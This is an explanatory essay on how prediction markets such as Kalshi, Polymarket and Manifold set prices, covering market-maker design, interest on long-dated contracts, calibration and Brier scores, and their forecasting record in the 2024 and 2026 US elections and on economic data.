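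The size of the losses tells us a little more about why people bet. Almost half of the two million Polymarket accounts active since early 2025 gained or lost less than $10, according to The Edge Singapore, which fits betting out of curiosity or for fun better than a last attempt to buy a house. But more than 100,000 accounts lost at least $1,000, according to Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*. Some of their owners may have been spending money on a hobby, while others may have lost most of their savings.

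## Theory of prices and incentives: why a betting market might forecast well

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that market prices make use of knowledge scattered among many people, which no central planner could collect. If a mine floods and the price of tin rises, manufacturers on other continents use less tin without hearing of the flood. The economists who introduced the Iowa election market to researchers in 1992 cited Hayek to justify reading its prices as forecasts.

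The same reasoning applies to the ski resort contract. One trader knows that the resort's snow machines have broken down, another has studied the weather models, and a third has heard when the lift staff start work. Each buys or sells accordingly, and the price comes to reflect all three pieces of information, although no trader has more than one.

### The marginal trader

A few informed traders can keep a price accurate even when nearly everyone else knows nothing or is betting on a favourite. Suppose 1,000 fans of a football team will each pay 70 cents for a Yes contract on it, when its true chance of winning is 60 per cent. One trader who knows this can buy the 1,000 No contracts on the other side at 30 cents each, spending $300 and making an average profit of $100. If several such traders compete, they undercut one another until Yes costs about 60 cents. Economists call them marginal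 traders because their trades set the price.

*Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of the play-money market Manifold, uses this idea to explain why election prices can be accurate even though many traders let their political preferences affect their bets. It adds that correcting prices depends on informed people being willing to trade. On Manifold, even randomly placed trades shifted prices for weeks, with larger shifts in markets that had fewer traders.

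The marginal trader also needs enough money. Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges that limited each person to a few thousand dollars, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). Those limits held back well-informed traders, but also stopped a rich, mistaken trader from moving the price very far. Without them, such a trader can keep a price wrong for some time, until others bet enough to correct it.

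### Whose opinion the price reflects

When a contract trades at 62 cents, the average trader's estimate of the chance may be far from 62 per cent, as Manski (2005) showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*. He assumed that traders care only about expected profit and that each has a fixed budget, so everyone spends the whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. The price then depends on how much money there is on each side as well as on what traders believe.

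Suppose nine traders have $100 each and think an event has a 30 per cent chance. A tenth thinks the chance is 80 per cent. Their average belief is 35 per cent, however much money the tenth trader has.

| Tenth trader's budget | Average belief | Price if everyone bets the whole budget | Price if traders are cautious (logarithmic utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 35% | 30 cents | 35 cents |
| $600 | 35% | 40 cents | 50 cents |
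| $2,100 | 35% | 70 cents | 65 cents |

In the last row, the tenth trader's $2,100 buys 3,000 Yes contracts at 70 cents, and the other nine traders' combined $900 buys 3,000 No contracts at 30 cents. The Yes price has more than doubled since the first row, although no trader's beliefs have changed.

Even if rich and poor traders hold the same range of opinions, a price p shows only that the average belief lies between p² and 2p − p². That range is 25 to 75 per cent at a price of 50 cents, but only about 90 to almost 100 per cent at 95 cents.

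The last column of the table uses the logarithmic utility from the renter's example, which makes people bet only part of their money. The price then equals the average belief weighted by budget. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, a reply to Manski by the economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz, shows that in a broad class of models the price is usually close to the average belief. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean*, a 2004 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Manski's paper something of a red herring. Supporters of these markets claim that the price predicts events well, and Manski did not offer a way of combining people's information that predicts better.

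That is a fair reply, but how well the price predicts still depends on who has the money. The tenth trader's extra influence probably improves the price if she earned her $2,100 by forecasting well, but there is no reason to think so if she inherited it. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) makes the more general point that the price is unbiased if the traders' errors, weighted by the money behind them, cancel out, however unrepresentative the traders are. A market made up mostly of young men could forecast an election well, but it would go wrong if the traders with the most money assumed that the electorate was like them.

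Hedgers can also push a price away from the probability. The worker who insured his salary was willing to pay 12 cents for a contract with a 10 per cent chance of paying out. If enough people buy to hedge and few speculators sell to them, the price stays at 12 cents even though everybody knows the chance is 10 per cent. This is one reason *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* treats Kalshi's prices as a mixture of beliefs, attitudes to risk and trading costs.

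### Why nobody should trade

Marginal traders need someone to trade with, and Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions they won't find anyone. The conditions are that nobody needs insurance, everyone agrees on how to interpret evidence, and everyone is rational and knows that the others are too. Private information then gives nobody a reason to trade, even though it leaves people with different opinions about the odds. Anyone who offers a bet must have a reason to think it favourable, so the other side should turn it down. The economist Milton Harris named this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian who didn't want to join any club that would accept him.

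In their example, two people, here called Ann and Ben, consider an even bet of 1 dollar on an event. There are five possible situations, and each person can only partly tell which one they are in.

| Situation | How likely it is | Chance of the event | What Ann can tell | What Ben can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 2 or 3 |
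| 3 | 10% | 50% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | It is 5 | It is 4 or 5 |

The true situation is 3. From what Ann knows, the event has a two-thirds chance, so she wants to bet on it. From what Ben knows, it has a one-third chance, so he wants to bet against it. If neither thinks any further, they make the bet, and each expects to profit.

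Suppose Ann asks herself when Ben would accept. She would refuse the bet in situation 5, and Ben knows it. If he knew only that the situation was 4 or 5, he would infer from her acceptance that it was 4, where the event is 75 per cent likely and betting against it is a mistake. He would therefore refuse. So if Ben accepts, the situation can't be 4. It must be 3, where the odds are even and Ann has no advantage. Ben can reason about Ann in the same way. A small fee, or a slight dislike of risk, is then enough to stop the bet.

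Few real traders reason like this. Many overrate their own judgement, and people often disagree about what evidence means. But the theorem explains why trading would tend to stop in a market of careful profit-seekers. For trading to continue, someone has to lose money on average, whether because they enjoy betting, want insurance, misjudge the odds or want the forecast.

Some error also has to remain in the price, because if prices were always right, nobody could earn back the cost of the research that makes them right, so nobody would do it. *ForesightFlow* (2026) applies this 1980 result by the economists Grossman and Stiglitz to prediction markets.

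Fees keep some of the best-informed people out of the market. *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) models traders whose beliefs are correct on average but vary from person to person. With a price of 50 cents and a fee of 1 cent, anyone who thinks the chance is between 49 and 51 per cent has nothing to gain by trading, and these are the people closest to the truth. Fees barely distort the price, because the remaining optimists and pessimists roughly cancel out. Whelan found that under Kalshi's fee formula, even the cheapest contracts are priced only about 3 per cent below their true probability.

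### Savers, gamblers and sharps

In their May 2024 essay for the magazine Works in Progress, *Why prediction markets aren't popular*, Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that too few people would be willing to take the losses in these markets. They sort traders into savers, gamblers and "sharps", meaning professionals and skilled amateurs who trade on better analysis. Savers put large sums into shares because shares tend to grow, but they have no reason to put a pension into a negative-sum market. Gamblers want quick results and popular events. In late March 2024, people had bet only £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a minor match in Naples that was already being played. Without savers or gamblers, sharps could trade only with one another and would have little chance of profit.

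Sharps also need a big enough market. Whitaker and Mazlish imagine a contract that costs 50 cents and is really worth 60. If a $100 order is enough to push the price to 60, a trader who has done the research makes only a few dollars.

The essay's main weakness is its account of hedging. Whitaker and Mazlish accept that options, currency and insurance markets thrive despite being zero-sum, because one side wants protection. They argue that where people want to hedge an event, banks have usually built a better product, such as interest rate futures. My Awesome Newsletter's *Disagreements with Work In Progress Article* replies that weather and volatility derivatives once had all the same drawbacks and still became successful markets. This suggests that a lack of trading at one moment doesn't prove a lack of demand, although far more businesses hedge the weather than a herding rule.

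Whitaker and Mazlish predicted that the prediction market industry would not "dramatically expand" even if every legal barrier fell, though they hoped to be wrong. It has since expanded dramatically. When they wrote, only ten Kalshi contracts had more than $100,000 of trading. By October 2026, Kalshi was handling about $98 billion a month.

Richard Hanania (2026), a political commentator who once hoped that prediction markets would transform the search for truth, credits this essay with changing his mind. He thinks that the boom disproved its main claim but confirmed several of its larger points. Exchanges found no shortage of questions that settle quickly, or of people who wanted to gamble on them. But he sees a few large winners, many losers, and very little betting on fundamental questions, such as which economic policies lead to growth. He adds that the best forecasters can earn more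 doing other things, such as running hedge funds.

The boom supports the essay's account of how these markets work better than its forecast. Once gamblers arrived, professional trading firms followed, as Whitaker and Mazlish's argument implies. They were wrong to treat the law as a minor obstacle. The essay lists gaming among the subjects that exchanges couldn't offer in 2024, and sport now makes up most of the trading on Kalshi. They also underestimated demand for other subjects, although some of that trading is betting on the price of Bitcoin in the next hour, which is much more like playing a slot machine than doing research.

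### A sponsor who pays for the forecast

Someone who wants a forecast can pay for the losses, and the economist Robin Hanson designed a way to do this with a fixed limit on the bill. His paper *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) starts from a scoring rule, which pays a forecaster according to the probability they gave to what happened. If the payment rises with the logarithm of that probability, the forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability they believe.

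Hanson turns this into a market by letting anyone replace the current forecast. Each new forecaster collects the payment due on their own forecast and pays the amount due on the one they replaced. The intermediate payments cancel, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the payments due on the last forecast and the first, however many people take part.

Traders can use the rule without knowing any of this, because a computer can present it as an exchange that always has an offer open. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, give the formula. If traders hold q1 Yes contracts and q2 No contracts, the total they have paid is

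C = b × ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b)),

measured from its starting value, where b is a number that the sponsor chooses. Anyone who buys contracts pays the increase in C. The price of Yes is e^(q1/b) divided by the sum in the brackets, so it starts at 50 cents and rises as people buy.

Suppose a town sponsors a market on whether its river will flood, with b set at 100. A hydrologist thinks the chance is 80 per cent and buys 138.6 Yes contracts for $91.63, which raises the price from 50 to 80 cents. An engineer who has inspected the flood wall then pays $138.63 for another 155.8 contracts, which raises the price to 95 cents.

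| | If the river floods | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist | +$47.00 | −$91.63 |
| Engineer | +$17.19 | −$138.63 |
| Town | −$64.19 | +$230.26 |

The town can lose at most b × ln 2, or $69.31, which happens if traders push the price all the way to the correct answer. They will do so if the market stays open until the streets flood, so the town should close it earlier, while the forecast is still useful.

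Because the sponsor expects to lose, traders as a group can expect to gain, so the no-trade theorem does not apply. A single trader can also move the price without waiting for someone to trade with. One market can cover every combination of several events at no extra cost to the sponsor. People can bet, for example, that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday, without changing the forecast for Monday. The market can require a great deal of computation when there are many events.

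But a small sponsor buys only a little research. With b at 100, someone who correctly moves the price from 50 to 60 cents makes about $2 on average. To make that trade worth $1 million, the town would have to set b at about 50 million and risk losing more than $34 million. Whitaker and Mazlish think that large trading firms would want profits in the millions, though skilled amateurs might work for less.

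Organizations have used the method on a modest scale. *Hanson's Automated Market Maker* mentions many such markets run at Microsoft. Hanson (2013), in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, describes DAGGRE, a market on foreign events funded from 2011 to 2013 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It had about 300 users a month. Its payments to them didn't depend on how well they forecast, so they lacked the financial reward for accuracy on which the theory relies.

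Sponsors are rare partly because prices are public, so those who benefit can leave someone else to pay. Whitaker and Mazlish add that instead of paying a crowd, a company can hire one good forecasting team, which will also explain its reasoning. Extra precision may not be worth much, since few decisions change when a probability moves from 60 to 63 per cent. They accept that a government might reasonably sponsor some markets for everyone's benefit. Hanania would like to see real money combined with prestige, perhaps through a university centre that tests how well different ideologies predict events.

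### Events that are years away

Another problem with contracts on distant events is that money tied up in them can't earn a return elsewhere. Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening, the contract settles in four years, and a savings account pays 4 per cent a year. A Yes contract that pays a dollar is worth 0.90 / 1.04⁴, or about 77 cents, today. The No contract has a 10 per cent chance of paying out and is worth about 8.5 cents. Together they are worth 85.5 cents, but the two sides have to put up a full dollar. At any Yes price between 77 and 91.5 cents, people who agree that the chance is 90 per cent have no reason to buy either contract, so an old price in that range can go uncorrected.

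When people disagree, the interest they give up while waiting for settlement also pushes prices towards 50 cents. If Yes costs 20 cents, someone who thinks it is worth 22 can expect a gain of 10 per cent on the stake. Someone who thinks it is worth 18 has to pay 80 cents for No and can expect only 2.5 per cent. If the contract settles in two years, the savings account pays about 8 per cent over that time, so the optimist buys Yes and the pessimist stays out.

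Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. By early 2026 Kalshi paid 3.25 per cent and Polymarket 4 per cent, according to Maresca (2026), *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*. With interest at Kalshi's rate, the four-year contract would be worth about 87 cents instead of 77. The exchanges pay interest on a position's current value, so a trader whose contracts halve in price earns half as much. Interest also offsets less of the forgone return for a trader who would otherwise buy shares and expects them to return 10 per cent a year.

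Too few long contracts have settled since then to show whether interest makes prices more accurate, so Maresca simulated a market with AI models as traders. Each session had ten traders, with $10,000 each and a noisy but fairly good clue about the event's true probability, which was either 5 or 95 per cent. The event settled after four days or two years, with or without interest, and Maresca ran each version 100 times.

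| | Average pricing error | Share of wealth in contracts at the end | Gap between buying and selling prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% | 1.3 cents |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% | 2.7 cents |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 62% | 2.3 cents |

Waiting two years added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and paying interest removed about 83 per cent of that. Maresca's version of the standard theory had predicted an added error of about 6 points. He concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, because distant events are also harder to predict. The larger effect was on participation, which matters because a market with little money in it is easier to manipulate.

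The design probably makes interest payments look more effective than they are. Maresca left out AI traders with a low tolerance for risk because they hardly used the market in trial runs. Every trader also received the same amount of evidence for free, whether the event was days or years away. Interest can compensate traders for waiting, but it doesn't reward them for gathering evidence. Unlike the rational traders in Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, the AI traders were willing to trade with no motive except profit, and they traded about $135,000 a session in the four-day version without interest.

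### What gamblers' losses can pay for

Gamblers can unintentionally subsidize a market, as a sponsor would. Their losses reward the people who correct prices, so a market with many careless bettors can be more accurate than one with a few careful bettors. Nobody has to organize this subsidy or raise money for it, and everyone else gets the forecast for free.

The payment is also rather inefficient, because the losses come from the same mistakes that distort the price. Professionals don't have to remove a distortion completely. Kalshi's makers, for example, profit from takers' preference for Yes without competing that profit away. How accurate prices are in practice depends on whether the professionals' money outweighs the gamblers', which can't be determined from theory alone.

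Gamblers also determine which subjects get precise odds. They pay for precise odds on football matches, which are of little use to anyone who isn't betting, and on presidential elections, which matter to nearly everyone. They pay much less for forecasts of a drug trial, a treaty or the effect of a tax. The contract on whether unemployment will pass 9 per cent before 2030 would be useful to a government, but it may take years to settle and few people would bet on it for fun. Its price is therefore likely to be less reliable than that of a contract on tonight's match, although the website displays both in the same way.

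Exchanges can replace some questions that take years to settle with ones that settle soon, for example by listing next month's inflation figure instead of the average for the decade. Hedgers can also pay for forecasts on subjects that don't interest gamblers. When the Californian goat herder wanted his contracts, Susquehanna had a reason to study a state wage rule that almost nobody else wanted to bet on. But hedgers pay for research only while their risk lasts, and only on events that could hurt their business.

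## Accuracy on real markets: comparing prices with outcomes

The outcome of one contract can't show whether its price was right. If a ski resort had a 62 per cent chance of opening by the deadline, 62 cents was a good price whether or not it opened. Researchers therefore compare the prices of many settled contracts with their outcomes.

### Two ways to score a forecast

One method is to check calibration, meaning how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a hundred contracts traded at 62 cents, about 62 of them should have paid out.

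The other is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 62 per cent scores (0.62 − 1)², or 0.144, if the event happens, and 0.62², or 0.384, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

A forecaster can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose Democrats win five of ten races, and four forecasters have each stated the Democrat's chance in each race.

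| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Winners called | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in every race | Yes | None | 0.25 |
| 80% in five races (Democrats win four), 20% in the rest (they win one) | Yes | 8 of 10 | 0.16 |
| 70% and 30% in the same two groups | No | 8 of 10 | 0.17 |
| 60% in the five races Democrats win, 40% in the five they lose | No | 10 of 10 | 0.16 |

The forecaster who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated but useless. The one who picks every winner scores no better than the one who misses two, because forecasts of 60 per cent were too close to 50. The 70 and 30 per cent forecasts are also too close to 50, but correcting them to 80 and 20 improves the score by only 0.01. Most of a good score comes from resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

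### When 70 cents means 83 per cent

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured the calibration of Kalshi and Polymarket using 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts, up to the end of 2025. For each subject and length of time before settlement, Le estimated a number called the slope, which converts the odds implied by a price into the odds at which events really happened:

real odds = (price odds) to the power of the slope.

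The full formula also adjusts for any general lean towards Yes or No. A slope of 1 means the price needs no correction. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50 cents, as in the favourite-longshot bias, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

A week before settlement, the slope for political contracts on Kalshi was 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 0.70 to 0.30, or 2.33. Raising 2.33 to the power of 1.83 gives actual odds of 4.71, or a probability of about 83 per cent. The same calculation gives a 30-cent political contract an actual probability of about 17 per cent.

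| Subject | Last hour | 12 to 24 hours before | 2 to 7 days before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sport | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

The price of a contract on tomorrow's match is close to the probability of the outcome. In the last hour of a weather contract, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of only about 64 per cent, and Le suspects that traders overreact to the latest forecast. More than a month ahead, prices in nearly every subject are too close to 50 cents. Traders' reluctance to tie up money for long would have roughly this effect, though Le's data can't test this explanation.

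Politics was the worst-calibrated subject. Its prices missed the observed frequencies by 11.7 percentage points on average, while no other subject missed by more than 2.2. Politics still had the best Brier score, 0.119 compared with 0.185 for sport, because its prices separated winners from losers well even though they were too close to 50%. Sports prices were well calibrated, but matches are hard to predict. Perfect recalibration would have improved the political score by only 0.024.

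Le also found that large political trades on Kalshi came at worse-calibrated prices. The slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to an actual probability of about 81 per cent in a large trade and 73 per cent in a single-contract trade. This does not fit well with the theory that big traders know more. The gap was not replicated on Polymarket, and there was no clear gap in sport.

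These estimates are less precise than one might expect from 353 million trades, because many trades depend on the same outcome. A million trades on one candidate still cover only one election. Allowing for this made Le's margins of error about 50 times wider, and roughly half of the variation between the slopes was noise. The political pattern remained, and appeared in most of the ten kinds of political contract that Le examined separately. It seems reasonable to adjust political prices, and any prices a month or more before the outcome, slightly away from 50 cents, but the right size of the adjustment may change over time.

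### Counting correct calls

Much of the public argument uses a cruder measure, the share of contracts in which the side priced above 50 cents won. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* (2025) covers more than 2,500 markets on four exchanges, with $2.4 billion of trading, during the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. On PredictIt, a small exchange that capped each trader's stake at $850 per contract, the side priced above 50 cents won in 93 per cent of markets, according to PredictStreet's *The Accuracy Paradox* (2026). Nechepurenko's *Price as Focal Point* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that the most visible exchange, which also had the most money, was the least accurate.

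Scoring by direction alone treats a correct call at 51 cents the same as one at 99, and it favours exchanges that list easy questions. An exchange with perfectly calibrated prices that listed 400 safe seats at 99 cents and 35 close ones at 60 would call about 417 of the 435 races correctly, or 96 per cent. An equally well-calibrated exchange that listed only the close races would call about 60 per cent correctly.

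After the 2026 midterms, Kalshi and Polymarket each reported that the market favourite had won in 98 per cent of races. Favourites can win that often only if few races are close, and R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026) concludes that the country needs more competitive elections. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, wrote the morning after the vote that markets had largely beaten late polls at picking the winners of several key races. That result depends heavily on which races are chosen.

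Lists of misses have the same weakness. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) reports that, a few days before the midterms, the Wall Street Journal pointed to election surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. If prices are accurate, candidates priced at 80 cents should still lose one time in five. Three upsets would therefore be unremarkable in a hundred elections, though they would count against the markets if there had been only ten.

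### Markets against poll-based models in 2024

The claim that markets beat polls goes back to the Iowa exchange. Nechepurenko cites a 2008 study in which the exchange's prices did better than polls in 451 of 596 comparisons made more than 100 days before an election. This result is mostly of historical interest, because the comparisons cover a handful of elections and a poll only measures how people would vote when it is taken. A fairer comparison is with a statistical model that turns polls into a probability of winning.

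*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, by the statistician Harry Crane and the economist Koleman Strumpf, compares prices with outcomes using trading data that Kalshi supplied. Crane and Strumpf scored each forecaster every day from 7 October to 5 November 2024 and averaged the results, though Kalshi's House contracts opened only on 31 October.

| Average Brier score | Presidency | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
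|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist (model) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

Every exchange beat every model on the presidency, but that column covers only one election. Kalshi's price gave Trump about a 57 per cent chance and the models gave him about 50. Trump won, so Kalshi scored roughly 0.43², or 0.185, and the models about 0.25. If Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored 0.57², or 0.325, and the models would have beaten it by a similar margin. Trump's victory was only 1.14 times as likely under Kalshi's forecast as under the models', which is very little evidence that Kalshi's was better. Scoring the forecasts on 30 different days still tests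 them against the same election. The battleground states add little, because Trump won all seven and polling errors tend to run in the same direction across states.

The same problem helps to explain why Polymarket came first here, while the biggest exchange came last in Clinton and Huang's study. Polymarket gave Trump the highest price, which was closest to the outcome because he won. Clinton and Huang's ranking covers thousands of contracts and uses a different measure. Saiegh's *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* gives another ranking. Forecasts from the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index did best, the polling models underestimated Trump's chances, and prediction markets tended to overestimate them. Since Trump won, the outcome alone can't show that the markets overestimated his chances, so that judgement needs some other measure.

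Crane and Strumpf also asked whether someone could have made money by trusting a model. Each day, an imaginary trader compared the model's probability with Kalshi's price and bought one contract on whichever side the model thought was too cheap. If Kalshi priced Trump at 57 cents and the model gave him a 50 per cent chance, the trader bought Harris for 43 cents.

Betting on The Economist's forecasts for the presidency lost the whole stake, and betting on either of the other models' forecasts lost 92 cents per dollar. In the battleground states, losses ranged from 50 to 83 cents per dollar. Returns were close to zero in the Senate races, with a gain of 5 cents for FiveThirtyEight and a loss of 7 cents for The Economist. The test is useful because a model with information missing from the market price should have made a profit. But the presidential test repeats nearly the same losing bet for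 a month, so its result mostly reflects who won.

FiveThirtyEight's model did outperform Kalshi's prices on the House. It was more accurate in 20 of the 24 districts, and a trader who followed it would have earned 58 cents per dollar. It also did better on which party would control the House, scoring 0.233 against Kalshi's 0.264 (lower is better), and a trader who followed it there would have earned 32 cents per dollar. The district contracts drew only $236,000 in total, compared with $168 million for the two main presidential contracts, so traders had little reason to correct the errors. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that six days of trading on 24 seats is a small sample.

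### Who set the price

Critics argued in 2024 that prediction markets leaned towards Trump because their customers were young men. Kalshi's election traders were 86 per cent male, and half were under 30. But when weighted by the money they bet, they lived in places where only 28 per cent had voted Republican, and they still put 60 per cent of that money on Republican positions.

| Trades per person | Share of traders | Share of money | Return after fees |
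|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Customers who traded once put 73 per cent of their money on Harris. Among those who made ten trades or fewer, people from more Republican areas bet more on Republicans. Customers with more than 100 trades supplied 93 per cent of the money, and the politics of their home area made no difference to which side they took. On PredictIt in 2016, where a cap on stakes limited how much heavy traders could bet, registered Democrats put 36 per cent of their contracts on Trump and registered Republicans put 58 per cent.

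This is the most direct evidence so far that marginal traders set the price, but it is still a little indirect, because Crane and Strumpf infer who set prices from who traded most. Heavy traders' returns also look better partly because they mostly backed the candidate who won. Le's finding that large political trades were badly calibrated doesn't necessarily contradict this evidence, since Le sorted trades by size, and someone who trades 5,000 times may make small trades.

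### The 2026 midterms

The markets did less well in their second test, the midterms, which had hundreds of races. The New York Times found that for most of the campaign the markets performed no better than poll-based forecasts, according to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). They pulled ahead only near Election Day, as polls and forecasts went out of date. If that is why they pulled ahead, their advantage was speed, which matters more to a news editor in the last week than to a campaign deciding in September where to spend its money.

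Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster of 2026*, reports that his own model beat both exchanges for almost all of the campaign except the final days. He adds that the Times scored only individual races, and that his model also gave better odds on control of Congress. According to Morris's *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election, second in Senate* (2026), his model gave Democrats a 98 per cent chance of taking the House on the eve of the vote, Kalshi's price implied 94 per cent, and Democrats won easily. But a Democratic win was only 1.04 times as likely under his model's forecast as under Kalshi's, so the result is even weaker evidence for his model than Trump's victory was for the markets.

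Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with strong records, compared the accuracy of its own team, the Superforecasters, with Polymarket's on 16 Senate races. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average scores of 0.086 for the team and 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better). Those scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where votes were still being counted. With a Republican win there, the team would average 0.108 and Polymarket 0.130.

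Iowa accounts for about two-fifths of the difference between the average scores, although both forecasts there were close to 50 per cent. The Superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52 per cent chance and Polymarket gave him 43. He won, so they scored 0.230 and 0.325 respectively. Another third of the difference comes from Ohio and Michigan, where Democrats also won and the Superforecasters had given them better chances than Polymarket had. Polymarket's forecasts were closer in Maine and Nebraska.

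In both elections, the exchanges rated Republicans' chances higher than Silver Bulletin did. They put Trump's chances about seven points higher in 2024, and in 2026 they put Democrats' chances a couple of points lower in the House and about six points lower in the Senate. This made the markets more accurate in 2024, a good year for Republicans, and less accurate in 2026, a good year for Democrats. Two elections are too few to show whether the markets had real insight in 2024 or a consistent Republican bias that happened to match the result.

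### Interest rates and inflation

Economic figures come out every month, so they give researchers more independent events than elections do. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper that doesn't speak for the Fed, compares the average size of the errors in forecasts from Kalshi's prices and from the usual sources.

| Forecast | Compared with | Result |
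|---|---|---|
| Fed interest rate, about 150 days ahead | New York Fed's survey of professionals | About equal |
| Fed interest rate, the day before the decision | Interest rate futures | Kalshi better |
| Headline inflation | Average of economists polled by Bloomberg | Kalshi better |
| Inflation without food and energy | Bloomberg average | About equal |
| Unemployment | Bloomberg average | About equal |

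On the day before each Fed meeting since 2022, the outcome with the highest probability on Kalshi was the one that happened. This is impressive, but the sample is small because the Fed meets only eight times a year, and its decision is often fairly obvious by then. The comparison with futures is also slightly unfair, because a futures price reflects the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 90 per cent chance of no change and a 10 per cent chance of a quarter-point cut, the futures price implies a cut of 0.025 points, which will be at least slightly wrong whatever happens. Kalshi's most likely outcome is "no change", which will usually be exactly right.

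Economists polled by Bloomberg publish their forecasts before the figures come out, so Kalshi's traders can read them. The traders could have matched the economists on unemployment mostly by copying them. But they beat the economists on headline inflation, which suggests they did more than copy, perhaps by reacting to news that arrived after the economists had answered.

Diercks and colleagues think Kalshi's main contribution is a full range of probabilities, updated all day. If a contract on inflation above 0.3 per cent costs 30 cents and one on inflation above 0.4 per cent costs 10 cents, the chance of a reading of exactly 0.4 per cent is about 20 per cent. Economists' surveys often give only a single best guess. GDP growth, unemployment and inflation without food and energy had no options market from which to work out such a range.

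### Betting on whether a stranger will go to the gym

The markets discussed so far concern public events, for which anyone can look up the evidence. *Crowds Believe in You* examines 6,150 markets on the play-money site Manifold in which users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The final prices averaged 49.4 per cent, but the answer was yes in only 45.0 per cent of cases. Markets that other users opened about outside events were almost exactly calibrated, with an average price of 42.8 per cent and a yes rate of 41.9 per cent.

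The optimism about personal goals appeared within a day of other users starting to trade, even when the person who set the goal never placed a bet. In markets about outside events, traders pushed the opening price down towards the rate at which such events usually happen. They barely lowered it for personal goals, though outcomes nobody would want, such as falling ill, were not overpriced. Traders who had dealt with the person before picked the winning side no more often than strangers did.

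People usually knew better than other traders how markets about their own lives would turn out. Their trades accounted for 38 per cent of the price movement towards the right answer, compared with 9 per cent for the creators of markets about outside events. Much of the 38 per cent came near the end, when they could see how the gym visits or the thesis were going.

Correcting the prices using the pattern from earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5 per cent. The traders' main fault, the reverse of the timid forecaster's, was that they couldn't tell who would succeed from who wouldn't, and lowering every price by four points doesn't help with that. The typical market had nine traders besides its creator, all betting play money. Real money might draw out more information, but it would also give people a reason to bet against their own goals and then fail on purpose, for example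 by skipping the gym.

### What a price adds to what is already public

Traders read polls, models and economists' forecasts before they bet. A price that only copied the best of these would have an excellent Brier score but add no new information. In *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, Yglesias (2026) made this complaint in September about the midterm markets, which, like the polls, predicted a very good year for Democrats. He still found them useful as a quick check on whether people with money at stake believed the polls.

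A direct test would combine the price with the best public forecast and check whether the combination is more accurate than the forecast alone. The test with the imaginary trader does the reverse and checks whether a model adds anything to the price. In the 2024 presidential race, traders weren't copying the models, since market prices put Trump's chances 5 to 10 points higher than the models did for months. It matters more whether the markets will be right the next time they disagree that much with the models, which can be tested only about once every four years.

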